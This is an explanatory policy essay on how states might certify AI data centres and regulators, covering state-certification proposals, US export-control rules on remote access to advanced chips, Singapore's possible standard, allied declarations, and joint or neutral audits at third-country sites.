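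Under one proposed arrangement, state A would have to license AI models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft, and report customers who trained frontier models. It could not rent computing to an unlicensed company. State A's regulator would check the facilities, but state B would see only the verdict on A as a whole.

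Trade restrictions would enforce certification decisions. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified state, and could also ban chip exports to that state. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to adopt these bans to be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. With this requirement, the bans would apply by default, and a government that wanted to trade with an uncertified state would have to change its own law and risk its own certificate. If one large market left, however, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

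The idea comes from three existing systems:

- In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards and audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. It doesn't license pilots or ban flights itself. Other states use its standards to do that. The United States can keep out a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.
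- In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits its member states, which certify the ships that fly their flags. Officials in a foreign port can then inspect a ship and detain it if the certificate turns out to be wrong.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks whether states have adopted its 40 recommendations against money laundering, and whether the rules work in practice. It puts states with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list.

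Trager and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that certifying states works, but neither is strong. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. However, aircraft also became safer for many other reasons. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but this measures compliance with rules, not how much money criminals launder.

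#### Why they would keep international inspectors out

The main reason for certifying states rather than companies is to protect the companies' secrets. International inspectors would probably learn the leading companies' methods, and some might pass them on. If a state's own regulator inspects the companies, the secrets can stay in that state. Each government also keeps some freedom in writing its regulations.

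A small state without AI inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared that agency's inspections to those of a lift company. Blix remarked that a notice saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible. The comparison counts against the main proposal, because a powerful state would inspect its own companies.

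B's regulator would have this complaint. A's certificate would be evidence that A had a law, a regulator and the means to enforce its rules, but not that the company in the example can halt a run within ten minutes. A could be strict with every company except the one it cared about most. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so A could remove a project from the system by putting the army in charge of it.

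Trager and colleagues expect that some leading states would want to do their own checks abroad, as the United States does in aviation. They warn that insisting on this would make the organisation's certificate less valuable.

A and B would also have to run the organisation together. The great powers broadly agree that flying should be safe and that fewer states should have nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more. A government might also use the organisation to study its rivals' companies. One suggestion is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the atomic energy agency does for nuclear technology. A and B would then both have seats, but they could still deadlock.

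#### What has changed since 2023

The import ban looks like the weakest part. For products only distantly connected to a model, it would be hard to defend in trade law and to enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes certifying states, but would enforce this by barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. Chips are much easier to control, because few companies make the best ones and customs officers can recognise them. But the threat only works against a state that can't make advanced chips itself.

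Certifying a state is also hard. One of the 2023 proposal's authors later helped lead the World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries, which used only public information. But assessors would need A's inspection files to decide whether A enforces its rules against a favoured company, and A would be reluctant to show those files to anyone.

The paper expressed hope that states could agree on a structure within six months of a global summit, and pointed out that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month. Three years later, no such organisation appears to exist.

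### How the United States approved data centres abroad

The United States could start approving data centres without an international organisation because it already controlled chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended an older programme for trusted buyers to data centres in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An operator applies once, and if it satisfies BIS about its security, American exporters can send it chips without applying for a licence each time.

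The programme's guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An operator needs a record of meeting established standards for physical, cyber and personnel security at large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. It also needs a record of complying with American export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. Accepting a plan makes sense for an unbuilt data centre, but the approval then shows only that the government found the plan credible.

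Only operators on a published list benefit from the programme. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text for the programme, an operator that is turned down faces no new licence requirement and can still apply for ordinary licences. B could take the same approach to facility certificates by letting a company with A's certificate skip part of a review. If B refused, the company would only have to go through the normal review, and A would have less to retaliate against.

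In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the programme in two as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies based in favoured countries could get a "universal" approval if they put no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside those countries. Other companies could seek a "national" approval. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the revised programme as a way to ease exports to destinations that raised no security or foreign policy concerns.

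The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. The rescission probably also ended the split into universal and national approvals. It is unclear whether the original 2024 programme is open to new applicants, so an operator planning a site should not rely on it.

The programme's guidelines exclude sites in Macau and in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, so it was never an arrangement between rival states. The approval also had no standing with any other government.

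### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't import American chips could still rent them in another country. From 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule aimed to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping the chips, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

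#### Computing power for Chinese companies

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS decides each application case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would take about 38 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start licensing models, and more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>,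 the level in the Illinois Act. A Chinese company can therefore still rent a useful amount of computing at one site without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a leading model.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one if they share resources and balance work between them. So a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading a single training run over several connected sites. Applying this rule requires finding out which sites are connected, which can't be determined from a chip count.

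The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. For example, a data centre that bought its chips to serve European banks needs a licence before it rents that much power to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people, are exempt. This spares ordinary online businesses, but somebody must then judge what a customer's computing is for. The power-monitoring methods would not settle this, because companies train recommender systems too, and an alarm that detects training may not show what kind of model a customer is training.

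#### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This exemption applies to the five-country requirement, so an American operator still seems to need a licence to provide significant computing to a Chinese company.

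BIS has some reason to treat American operators differently, since American courts have jurisdiction over an American parent company. But as with the FCC's ban on laboratories based on their location, a Malaysian operator can't qualify for the exemption by running a better site.

The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers, including who owns them, and does not provide for an auditor or a certificate. BIS reviews case by case any application to serve a Chinese company, so it could in principle give weight to an independent audit of a site's customers and chips, though nothing published so far commits it to doing so.

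The rule resembles certification of states in one respect. BIS will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export system. These penalties are much like those in the 2023 proposal, but the United States decides alone, and no international body tells a country judged to tolerate evasion what to fix.

### The standard that Singapore might write

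On 1 December 2026, two weeks after BIS released the rule, Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters that the United States wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question"; the other half is who can use it remotely.

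Neither government appears to have published such a standard or named anyone to audit against it. Helberg's remarks suggest that it would mainly cover truthful reporting of computing use, meaning that the chips are where the operator says they are and the operator knows who its customers are. Helberg is not reported to have mentioned halting a training run or containing AI systems. A data centre could meet such a standard and still fail both of B's rules.

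Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country could facilitate American checks on how companies there use the chips. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), he added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, although it would make sure that businesses obeyed the law and met other countries' export requirements. The difference between those two positions is small. In practice, it seems to mean that Singapore would allow American checks and act on breaches of its own laws, but would not take over enforcing American ones.

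These would be second-party checks, not certification. Singapore can offer them because it is on good terms with the United States and badly wants to keep its supply of chips. Its authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based there, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to China. An auditor who counted the chips every few months could help detect such diversion.

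If Singapore did write a standard, it would then need an American agency to accept certificates issued under it. Helberg works for the State Department, but the Commerce Department grants the licences, and according to the press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. An agency can obstruct diplomats' promises, as OSHA did after the 1998 agreement with Europe. Singapore should therefore ask the Commerce Department to state in writing what a certificate would do, such as shorten the review or lower the chance of refusal.

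A Singapore standard could also be useful between rivals, but only if Singapore designed it carefully. China has no reason to accept a certificate whose purpose is to show that Chinese companies are absent. The scheme could instead certify facts and leave each state to judge them. An auditor would certify, for example, that a site had 5,000 chips, that it rented 900 of them to a company with a Chinese parent, and that its records matched the electricity bill. Both states could accept these findings even if the United States treated the rental as grounds for requiring a licence and China treated it as ordinary business.

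### What allies have promised one another

A group of friendly states could agree on a standard more quickly than the whole world could. Trager and colleagues point out that members would share secrets more readily and trust each other's judgement more, but that states outside the group would feel less bound by its rules.

The United States launched the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. They broadly agreed to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and it does not appear to provide for audits or certificates, or to require members to accept one another's assessments. Eleven months after Singapore signed, the United States put it on the list of countries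 that need chip licences, so signing evidently did not remove the need for evidence about particular sites.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026, according to the text published by Government.nl (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

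The declaration's signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with oversight by those authorities and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The word "recognized" refers to the standards, and the declaration does not oblige Japan, for example, to accept an evaluation by a French firm. It also has no equivalent of accreditation to establish that an evaluator is competent.

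The declaration is about models and their developers. It does not mention data centres or certificates, but two of its commitments would help anyone who wanted to create a facility scheme:

- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. Regulators in different countries could then see whether two evaluators reached the same result on the same model.
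- The developers will have fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. This is B's halt rule without the ten minutes. An auditor couldn't fail a company that took six hours, because the declaration has no time limit and no test.

A few governments from this group could add both and let each other's auditors watch the result. This would be a modest project among allies, and the companies have already accepted the principle. It would be less useful to a rival, which had no part in choosing the limit and might reasonably suspect that those governments had picked one their own companies could easily meet.

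### What rivals might accept

No proposal published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include mutual recognition of AI facility certificates between rival states. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, likely to be based in Shanghai, and issued an action plan for global AI governance that supports common standards. Neither seems to include recognition of facility audits. Western proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly rely on new inspections and monitoring equipment, and contain little about existing certification bodies.

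#### Who has leverage

A state will accept an awkward certificate scheme only if it loses something by refusing. By one estimate, American companies operate 48 per cent of the data centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. The US government has the least need for a foreign auditor at those sites, because it can demand information and give orders through the parent company. At many of the other sites, it can respond to a refusal by withholding chips.

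The estimate counts money, not AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to who controls the computing. The American leverage it shows is mainly over third countries. A Malaysian operator may go out of business without American approval, but a Chinese operator with Chinese chips and Chinese customers can operate without it. The United States therefore has the least influence over its rivals, with whom mutual recognition would matter most.

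China has a different kind of leverage, because data centres in South-east Asia would like to keep Chinese companies as customers and because the Chinese government can retaliate in other industries, as it did over the laboratories.

#### A site in a third country

For these reasons, a first attempt would probably have a better chance at a data centre in a third country than at an American or Chinese one. Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese video company for its recommender system. The chips total about 32 million units of processing performance, well over the threshold. The operator believes it qualifies for the exemption, but American officials suspect the customer will train a language model at night.

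A certificate could give the United States evidence that it now has to gather by questioning exporters, while letting the Chinese company keep its computing and the Malaysian operator keep its customer. Neither the United States nor China would have to let the other into a building on its own territory. The secrets at risk would belong to a video company, which might care a great deal about them, though its government probably would not.

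The certificate could start with the number of chips each customer can use. An auditor can check this from the inventory, rental records and network settings, and the count would show whether the customer was above or below 760 H100s. A claim that the chips run only a recommender system is harder to check, because the auditor would have to see some of the customer's code or re-run part of its work, and the customer might refuse. A scheme that covered only the count would still settle cases near the threshold, but it wouldn't show whether the chips run only a recommender system.

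A reliable count could be the first of several items in a safety certificate, and the halt test would be a sensible second.

#### Joint audits or a neutral auditor

An American and a Chinese auditor could visit the Malaysian site together, take the same measurements and sign the same report, recording any disagreement next to the measurement it concerned. This avoids much of the problem of trust, because neither government would have to rely on an auditor who visited alone. The drawback is that each side sees whatever the other sees. That is tolerable at a site serving commercial customers, but probably not at one training frontier models, even with managed access. Joint audits also need scarce experts from both countries, so they would suit only a handful of sites.

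A neutral auditor would cost less and could visit more often, but one is hard to find. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and harsher measures. An auditor from any country that depends on American chips therefore has a reason to find against the Chinese customer, or at least has a government that would prefer it to. China has shown that it will punish a firm whose evidence it dislikes, which gives auditors a reason to find in the customer's favor, but the two pressures won't cancel out.

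Singapore is the obvious candidate, and it has experience issuing security certificates that other countries accept. But it is vulnerable to pressure, because it trades heavily with both rivals and is trying to get off the American list of risky destinations. Drawing auditors by lot from several countries would make either kind of pressure harder to apply.

The most promising version is probably for American and Chinese auditors to jointly check one measurable claim at two or three sites in third countries, with a neutral auditor present from the start. If the neutral auditor's results matched theirs for a year or so, the American and Chinese auditors could come less often. The United States would have to offer something in return, such as a faster licence decision for an audited site. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so a data centre operator or a government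 in the region could suggest it now.
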